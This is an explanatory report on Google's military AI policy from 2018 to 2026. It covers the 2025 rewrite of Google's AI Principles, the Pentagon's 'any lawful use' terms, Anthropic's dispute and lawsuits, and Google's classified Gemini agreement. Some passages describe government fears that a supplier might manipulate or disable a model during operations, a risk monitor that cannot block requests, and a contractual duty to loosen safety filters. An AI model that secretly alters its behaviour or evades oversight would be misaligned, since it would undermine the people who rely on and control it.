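In October 2018, four months after publishing the AI Principles, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Turner presents this as a result of the principles. Google said it withdrew both because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It also said it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to divide the contract among several suppliers.

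The principles probably did play a part. They did not bar general cloud contracts like JEDI, and Google cited them anyway, which suggests that it was still interpreting them cautiously so soon after the Maven protest. But the Pentagon planned to choose a single winner, and Google was unlikely to beat Amazon or Microsoft without the right certifications, so it gave up only a small chance of winning a very large contract.

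Google was less cautious with later contracts. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* values the contract at $1.2 billion and says it supports Israeli surveillance and military operations in Gaza and the West Bank. Google has said that Nimbus is for ordinary government ministries and is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. TIME reported in 2024 that Israel's defence ministry was a Google Cloud customer, and Perrigo wrote in 2025 that Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the Israeli military. In 2024 Google fired staff who protested against the contract.

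These accounts do not necessarily conflict. A government-wide contract can be mostly for civilian ministries and still give an army access to the same services. A rule about principal purpose is weak because the larger and more varied a contract is, the less any one use of it affects whether the rule applies.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal fight between Amazon and Microsoft, and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In December 2022 it awarded the new contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which would compete for individual orders worth up to $9 billion in total until 2028. The contract covered work at every classification level. A year before the award, Kurian had told Google's staff that the company could take part without breaching the AI Principles.

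Google's list of forbidden applications was the same in 2022 as in 2018. But by 2022 the Pentagon was willing to use several suppliers, Google had obtained more of the certifications it needed, and the Maven protest was four years in the past. It's therefore hard to believe that the principles alone kept Google out of JEDI. They gave it a respectable reason to withdraw when it also had other reasons, and once the other reasons were gone, the principles didn't prevent a contract of nearly the same size.

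### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new AI Principles in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. The post also covered a progress report and an updated safety framework. Its section on the principles didn't mention weapons or surveillance, so readers could learn that Google had dropped its promises about them only by comparing the new text with the old. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, a Bloomberg story (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), made that comparison using screenshots of the earlier page. Google left its original 2018 post online with a note at the top directing readers to the new version.

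Google's *AI Principles* of 2025 replaced the seven objectives and the list with three headings: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". The table compares the parts relevant to military work.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
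| International law and human rights | No AI whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should bring AI into line with these principles |
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | The same test in almost the same words |
| Human control | AI subject to "appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

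Google kept international law and human rights in the document but gave them a weaker role. In 2018 it said it would refuse projects that violated them. In 2025 it listed them, along with the user's goals and social responsibility, among the things its oversight should take into account. Hassabis and Manyika did write in their post that Google's work would stay consistent with both international law and human rights.

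They gave several reasons for the change. AI had grown from a specialised research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and other bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

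Hassabis expanded on this ten days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable language models were no longer confined to a few companies and that much of the technology had become a commodity. He added that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was unusually well placed, such as in defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. Speaking to Perrigo, he similarly distinguished commodity models, which anyone can obtain, from bespoke work, which Google would do in areas like cyber defence and biosecurity.

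Google could have kept its promise not to build weapons while selling Gemini as a general-purpose product and doing all the work on cyber defence and biosecurity that Hassabis described. The 2018 rules left plenty of room for selling general-purpose models to armed forces, and the 2018 post expressly allowed cybersecurity work. The argument about commodity models is serious, because if the Pentagon can get a similar model from someone else, a refusal by Google may change very little about what the Pentagon can do. But that is a reason to sell general-purpose models to armed forces, not a reason to drop the weapons clause. The outside frameworks don't justify dropping it either, since they are mostly about managing risk and do not forbid AI weapons.

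Critics therefore looked for other explanations. Turner quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed". He stressed that he had no inside information, but speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it would not make weapons. Trump had returned to office two weeks before the rewrite, so the timing fits this explanation, but it fits the official one about geopolitics about equally well. Amnesty International was more concerned with the effects than with the motive. In its press release *Global* (2025), its researcher Matt Mahmoudi said that Google had set a "dangerous precedent".

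The Pentagon's next contracts with Google were for AI itself. In July 2025 it gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, for military and administrative work. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff could use commercial models for unclassified work, starting with Gemini. Google had rewritten its principles five months before the July contracts. It may have had work like this in mind, but no public document shows that it did.

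### Did the principles change?

Hassabis has said repeatedly that the rewrite didn't change anything important. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios in February 2025. That April he told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental requirement had always been that the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

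Hassabis made this remark to a journalist a year before the agreement, and it became part of the 2026 dispute because Turner quoted it in his essay. Google told its staff something similar in 2026. At a Google DeepMind meeting in January, employees asked how partnerships with the Pentagon and the robot maker Boston Dynamics fitted the company's AI policies, according to Telecomlive's *Google sent 'clear message' to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. Tom Lue, the lab's vice president of global affairs, said that Google was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot, which cites Business Insider. Claw Times, citing the same report, quotes Lue describing the test as whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Hassabis told the meeting that he was comfortable with the company's position.

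Turner objects that weighing benefits against harms "is not a principle". He sees a principle as a commitment you make in advance so that you can't talk yourself out of it later, when the benefits look tempting. Nobody can violate a rule that amounts to deciding each case as it comes. Google used to name things it would not do. Hassabis helped remove those commitments, then said nothing had changed. Turner pointed this out in an internal discussion channel on his last day at the laboratory, and many colleagues there said they were disappointed.

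Hassabis has a stronger case than Turner allows. The 2018 document did contain the weighing test, both in the first objective and in the clause on overall harm, and Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) calls it "core" to the principles. Google had also warned that its approach might change. Hassabis objects to fixed rules in general, and told his biographer that if you draw bright lines years in advance, "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The 2018 list partly supports him, because Google wrote it for products with a single purpose and it fit Gemini poorly.

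A comparison of the two documents shows that Google's principles did change. In 2018, Google applied the weighing test only to overall harm, not to the clauses on weapons, surveillance and international law. A reviewer who concluded that a project was a weapon had to reject it, but under the new rules the reviewer goes on to ask whether the weapon would do enough good. Hassabis may have meant only that the values behind the rules were the same, which could well be true, but people outside the company cannot check his values as they could check a published list. If the old restrictions were badly drawn, Google could have revised them instead of dropping them. In March 2026, Turner drafted new ones that would have required human control over each use of force and forbidden AI profiling of people not already under investigation, while allowing missile defence and logistics.

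Google's internal review could still stop a military project after the rewrite. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the decision followed an ethics review, while Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". This is the best evidence for Hassabis's view that careful judgement can replace a fixed rule. But the reviewers in that case had a proposal that described a weapon. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it does not know what the customer is doing, and reviewers have very little to assess under a contract that allows any lawful use on a classified network.

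## What did the Pentagon ask for in 2026, and what did Google sign?

The Pentagon wanted all of its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" terms, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made them standard policy in January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions, and the government tried to shut it out of federal and military work. Google accepted the terms in late April, despite objections from hundreds of its staff.

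### The memo of 9 January

Hegseth announced the policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo to senior officials and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to get new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He ordered seven projects to speed this up. One was to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another was to offer GenAI.mil to all three million Pentagon staff at every level of classification. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that the website had opened in December for unclassified work only. To carry out the January plan, the Pentagon needed suppliers who would put their models on classified networks.

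It also wanted those suppliers to give up their usage policies, which list what customers agree not to do with a product. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave one of his under secretaries 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract to buy AI services.

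The deadline applied to the Pentagon's own officials, and Hegseth did not write what would happen to a company that refused. But he made no exceptions, so a supplier that wanted to keep its military customers would eventually have to accept the language.

Defense One (2026) explained that, under the term "any lawful use", AI would have to meet the same legal standard as any other use of force, but no higher one. A strike that would be a war crime if an officer planned it alone would still be a war crime if the officer had used a model. However, the term does not prevent uses that no law restricts, and Congress has written few rules for military AI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) pointed out that, without new laws, companies' contracts with the Pentagon could still have loopholes. The Pentagon's own lawyers are also the first to judge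 what is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge their judgement about uses on a classified network.

### Anthropic's two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the contract for up to $200 million that Google also received in July 2025.

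That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", terms that Hegseth later made standard. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, which became known as its red lines.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better models might one day remove that objection. He also argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them.

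The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a say in military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to call a supplier during an attack. Anthropic said that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's concern about how the red lines would have worked in an emergency is still fair, but it applies more to weapons than to the surveillance of Americans, which seldom has to be decided in minutes.

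### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential, and make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later counted it against the government that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as indispensable to it.

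Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

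In 2010, Congress created the power that Hegseth cited because it was worried about attacks on military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement and excluded the company only from supplying such systems. Talks were still going on, and that morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

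### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures late that month while the case went ahead. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. In the ruling, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war. When Google signed three weeks later, the courts had not settled whether the government could lawfully punish a supplier in this way.

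Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had stretched the definition of a supply chain risk to cover it. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. By August the government had largely abandoned the argument that Anthropic could access its models once they were in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and ruled only against the wider punishment.

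The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about the facts. Katsas was thinking of what a company might build into a model beforehand, which Anthropic does control. Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, and thought the government's behaviour showed no such fear. She cited the friendly email of 4 March and the government's talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, a newer model, in cybersecurity.

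For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by that month. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it up, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a prediction on, and a rehearing would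 not guarantee Anthropic a win.

### The terms Google accepted

Google's agreement amended its existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full details are classified and that The Information's report relied on an anonymous source. Many outlets have since quoted the same phrases, but most took them from The Information, so those reports are not independent evidence. However, Axios confirmed the "all lawful use" term with its own source, and Google's public statement resembles the reported wording on oversight. The reported terms are probably accurate, although other parts of the contract could qualify them.

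The main term lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", which covers both writing a training manual and planning an air strike. Google does not have to approve each new use.

The agreement also mentions the two subjects of Anthropic's red lines. It describes Gemini as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and adds that the Pentagon "should not" use it for these purposes. The word "domestic" leaves out surveillance of people abroad. The public parts of the agreement don't define "appropriate", so even a hasty approval of each target might count as oversight. The oversight condition might also apply to surveillance, in which case mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable if a person supervised it.

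Google also agreed that it has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google can still object to an unlawful operation, but the Pentagon already had no right to carry one out. A supplier that disagreed with the Pentagon's lawyers about what the law allows would also have trouble getting its view accepted.

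Finally, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, so an engineer can loosen them fairly easily. Removing a refusal trained into the model itself may require retraining the model. The reported wording clearly covers filters but may or may not oblige Google to retrain Gemini. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, reads it broadly. He told Nolan that if a technical safeguard blocks a lawful use the government wants, Google has to remove the safeguard.

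### Why lawyers call the limits unenforceable

Experts told Nolan that the agreement puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon to respect the limits on surveillance and weapons. The main reason is that the reported wording uses "should not" instead of "shall not". In a contract, "shall not" creates a duty that the supplier can enforce in court, while "should not" normally expresses a hope or a recommendation. Alex Turner, who was still at Google DeepMind at the time, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and he was right, judging by the reported wording.

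Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for a million Americans from a data broker, which the legal experts Nolan consulted think is legal. It then asks Gemini to work out where each person lives, works and worships, and to list anyone whose movements near military bases look unusual.

If buying and analysing the records is lawful, the office has a lawful government purpose, so the main term allows the project. Most people would call this domestic mass surveillance. The office might answer that it is only analysing data that was already for sale, or that an analyst checks the list before anyone acts on it. Even without a good answer, it would only have done something it "should not" do. Gemini's filter might block the request to process the records, but the Pentagon could then ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google would have to help. Google might never learn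 what the request was for. If it did, it could complain, or decline to renew the contract as it did with Maven, but it could not veto the project.

Anthropic's red lines would have made the same project a breach of contract. Anthropic could not have detected the breach on a classified network, but if a contractor or an official had revealed the project, it could have pointed to a broken contract term. A binding term also gives the customer's own lawyers, who know what is happening on the network, a reason to stop a project before it begins.

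### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The best public evidence of how a company's AI model runs on military systems comes from the Anthropic case, because the government did not rebut Anthropic's description of how Claude runs there. Anthropic delivers a finished model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it, and Anthropic only responds to their requests and feedback. Once Claude is running, Anthropic cannot read what users type, change the model or switch it off. The model does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic must train and deliver a new one. The version for national security customers includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

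A supplier may still hear from other people how its model was used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software company about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for the designation, so asking such questions can count against a supplier. More often, a supplier does not know how its model was used. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei could not say what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab.

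Google's arrangements may differ in detail. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it provides "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". When an ordinary customer uses an API, requests pass through Google's own computers, but the programs at both ends of an API can also run inside a sealed building. Google's equipment for secret work is air-gapped, so Google could supply the machines and the interface without seeing any of the requests.

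A supplier therefore controls a model almost entirely through what it builds in before delivery. Katsas thought Anthropic might abuse this kind of control. Google's duty to adjust its safety settings gives the Pentagon some of that control, which helps explain why Bullock and other lawyers paid so much attention to that duty.

### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. None of the three companies' contracts is fully public. Anthropic's limits are known mainly from court records, OpenAI's from extracts and statements the company published, and Google's from press reports. The table shows what is known about each.

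| Subject | Anthropic's red lines | OpenAI's contract | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Certain kinds apparently prohibited | "Should not" happen |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | OpenAI said it supported Anthropic's limit | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety measures | Anthropic builds them in and cannot change them after delivery | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request |

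Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract gave "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain forms of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He also saw nothing in OpenAI's terms about adjusting or removing safety filters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, and was disappointed that it had received less public attention.

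Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that something elsewhere in it could undermine the assurances. Google's agreement may look worse partly because OpenAI chose which part to publish, presumably with its critics in mind, whereas Google's terms were leaked. OpenAI later said it would renegotiate some of its terms, so the comparison is with a contract that was still changing.

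Records released since then show that the Pentagon cared about refusals. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described documents about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had sued to obtain. The same month, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on documents suggesting that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for such a system. Even with full discretion over its safety measures, OpenAI could still decide to loosen them because a large customer asks. Google appears to have signed away its right to refuse such requests, at least for its filters, and this is the clearest difference between the two agreements.

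### Google's defence and the other companies

Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies that provide AI for national security. It called its agreement a responsible approach, with "industry-standard practices and terms". It also said it remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, it wrote that it "proudly" works with the US military. An unnamed Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement in its internal message about military partnerships.

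The claim about industry standards is partly true. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar language on lawful use, and Anthropic was the only AI laboratory to have refused, according to Nolan. However, the Pentagon had set this standard itself in January, so the companies' agreement does not show that they thought it wise. Google's terms were also not quite standard if Bullock is right that OpenAI had no duty to adjust its filters. Google can sincerely believe in the consensus and still have signed a contract that does not require the Pentagon to follow it.

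On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on using AI on classified networks, EconoTimes reported. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon had a practical reason to want several suppliers, because it had broken with Anthropic and was still using its model while looking for replacements. Having several also meant that no single company could do much to restrict the military by refusing.

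Neither Google nor the Pentagon has announced any change to the 2026 agreement's terms since April. The 180-day deadline passed on 8 July, and in September Michael said Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). He spoke after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune".

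## How did staff try to stop the 2026 agreement before it was signed?

Google's employees had about two months to stop the agreement. In late February they read in the press that the company was close to a deal with the Pentagon, and on 27 April they read that it had signed one. The fullest account of those months is Alex Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner ran much of the campaign, wrote about it after resigning, and is plainly disappointed in several of the people he describes. He quotes his own messages and public documents but only summarises private conversations, and he warns readers that they cannot check those summaries. Press reports confirm the petition, the amicus brief and the final letter to Pichai, and roughly how many people signed them. Turner is the only source for most of his dealings with executives.

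### Why Turner focused on Jeff Dean

Turner first objected to a different contract. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers shot dead at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner expected the company to be ready for sit-ins and strikes too, and did not think he could organise them.

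Turner decided that the number of protesters mattered much less than who they were. An AI laboratory depends on a few people who are hard to replace, so he thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, but Gemini would be at risk if ten of its stars were ready to leave. He saw Pichai as a businessman who would not be swayed by a speech about ethics but might change his mind to protect the business. In Hirschman's terms, Turner wanted to back up voice with a credible threat of exit.

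He then concluded that Dean alone might be enough. Dean was Google's chief scientist, co-led Gemini, had been the company's thirtieth employee and had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Turner saw an advantage in relying on one person, because Google could break up a larger group by offering its senior members, say, $15 million each to stay. Once a few had accepted, the others would not know who was still willing to leave, and nobody would want to go alone. But the plan would fail if Dean said no. Turner hoped Dean would say yes because Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, which Turner read as a promise to leave if Google supplied them.

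On 9 February, Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested he email Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian. None of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with him a few weeks later, and by then Turner had a more urgent contract to discuss.

### The petition and the open letter

Turner read about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic while he was at a Paris conference organised by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit. He tried to get the association's best-known members to speak out. Yoshua Bengio's office declined. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, said on stage that the association would probably poll its members on a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse. The association never held the poll or issued a statement, whereas academics had publicly backed the Maven protesters in 2018.

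Turner had more success with his colleagues. On 26 February he posted in Google DeepMind's current-events channel, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". He argued that a promise to stay within the law offered little reassurance, because the Pentagon considered its killing of more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela lawful. The post received over 125 heart reactions. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and privately invited them to sign a petition.

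The petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed two red lines. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported that these were the same as Anthropic's. Turner addressed the petition to Dean to let him know that his colleagues would support him if he confronted Pichai.

Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two. The New York Times reported more than 100, and Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* repeated that figure. Both counts could be right if people were still signing when the newspaper got its number. Many signatories also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries, but to improve their chances, they left this out of their demands. Turner later regretted conceding the point before any negotiation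 had begun.

Employees of Google and OpenAI were also signing an open letter, "We will not be divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear the other would give in, a strategy that works only if "none of us know where the others stand". They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse together. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by the evening of 26 February. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day.

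The number of signatories still grew to nearly 900 by 10 March, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories had correctly identified the companies' problem, but they could only show one another what staff thought, while each company needed to know what the other's executives would do.

### The brief for Anthropic

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief supporting the company. The non-profit Protect Democracy put the brief together. Nolan reported more than 30 signatories, while Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* gives nearly 50. Turner counts 18 from Google DeepMind and says he recruited eight of them. He also asked Dean, with encouragement from one of the organisers, and Dean signed.

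The employees wrote in a personal capacity, as experts. They argued that Anthropic had good technical reasons for its red lines, because today's models make things up, even developers cannot fully explain the models' decisions, and nobody can undo a lethal mistake. According to The Decoder, they compared using current AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to letting a child ride a tricycle on a motorway, which is physically possible but reckless. They also warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness.

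Google itself had largely stayed out of the dispute, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) noted, so Dean's signature attracted attention. Turner sent several memos to Google's lawyers suggesting that the company file its own brief. He argued that if the government got away with threatening Anthropic, it could make the same threat whenever it negotiated with Google. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

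Dean was the only Google executive to take a public stand, and Turner credits him for it. However, the brief he signed asked a court to protect Anthropic and made no request of Google. Dean could sign it without opposing any decision his employer had made, so it was a much smaller step than telling Pichai that he would leave.

### Why Pentagon officials distrusted Google

On 18 March the New York Times reported, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks said this was because Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. A former official said the brief had reminded decision makers of those protests. Some in the Trump administration worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then "bow out again".

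These sources were anonymous and described the views of some officials, not a decision by the Pentagon. But the concern is believable, because a military that builds a model into its work needs to know that the company will still be supplying it in two years, and Google had shown that its staff could make it give up a contract. The Maven protesters had therefore made Google a less attractive supplier eight years later, without anyone at the company having to make a threat.

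This distrust gave the Pentagon a reason to hesitate, but it may not have helped the people who wanted limits, because it also gave Google a reason to prove it was reliable. Accepting a contract with no right of veto was one way to do that. No public evidence shows whether this motive influenced what Google signed.

### Turner's framework

Before his lunch with Dean, Turner thought that if his plan worked, Pichai might ask Dean what it would take for him to stay, and that a vague answer could lead to a contract that only looked better. So Turner took holiday to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. He later published a generic version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which may differ from the one he circulated at Google.

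Turner's first red line required "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force. Google's eventual agreement contains a similar phrase, but Turner explained what he meant by his. An identifiable person would have to form an independent judgement about the target and the risk to civilians. A system that recommended targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly would not meet this requirement, even if an officer approved each one.

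The second red line prohibited using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation, whether an agency had collected the data itself or bought it from a broker. Under this rule, a Pentagon office could not have used Gemini to profile a million Americans from commercial phone records, which the 2026 agreement appears to allow.

Turner also addressed the problem that a supplier cannot see what happens on a classified network. In the published version, the company supplies AI for targeting or surveillance only where it can monitor the system and suspend service within 72 hours. On networks cut off from the company, it supplies only models for single tasks such as translation or maintenance, after removing as many of their other abilities as it can. The Pentagon wanted a general-purpose Gemini on its classified networks, which this rule would not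 have allowed.

A review body of seven senior employees would check contracts against the red lines. The chief scientist would appoint them, choosing at least four from AI research, two from the teams that work with government customers, and one from another field such as the law of war. The reviewers would normally have ten working days to review a risky contract before the company signed it.

They could not block a contract. The chief executive or the chief scientist could overrule them, but would have to explain the decision to them in writing. A yearly transparency report would tell all staff working on AI how often this had happened, though not the details. An employee assigned to a project that the body had found non-compliant could ask for the project's status and then refuse to work on it. The company could change or dissolve the body only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice and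 disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to make it hard for the company to dismantle the body quietly, the way Google had dropped its 2018 promises.

The framework's main weakness was that it relied on employees to enforce it. If Pichai overruled the review body five times in a year, staff would learn the number from the report, but they would have to protest or leave to change anything. Turner accepted this and described the framework as adding friction rather than preventing unethical deals. He says a leading legal expert on the military use of AI, whom he does not name, called it "actually pretty good".

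### The lunch with Dean and the message to Hassabis

Turner met Dean for lunch at Google's offices in Mountain View on 17 March. Several senior employees had signalled that they would support Dean if he took a firm stand with Pichai. Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that such a threat would probably have put at least one binding limit in the contract. This inference is weak. Dean may have threatened to leave without changing Pichai's mind, or he may have argued against the deal privately and lost. Turner also heard that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the deal.

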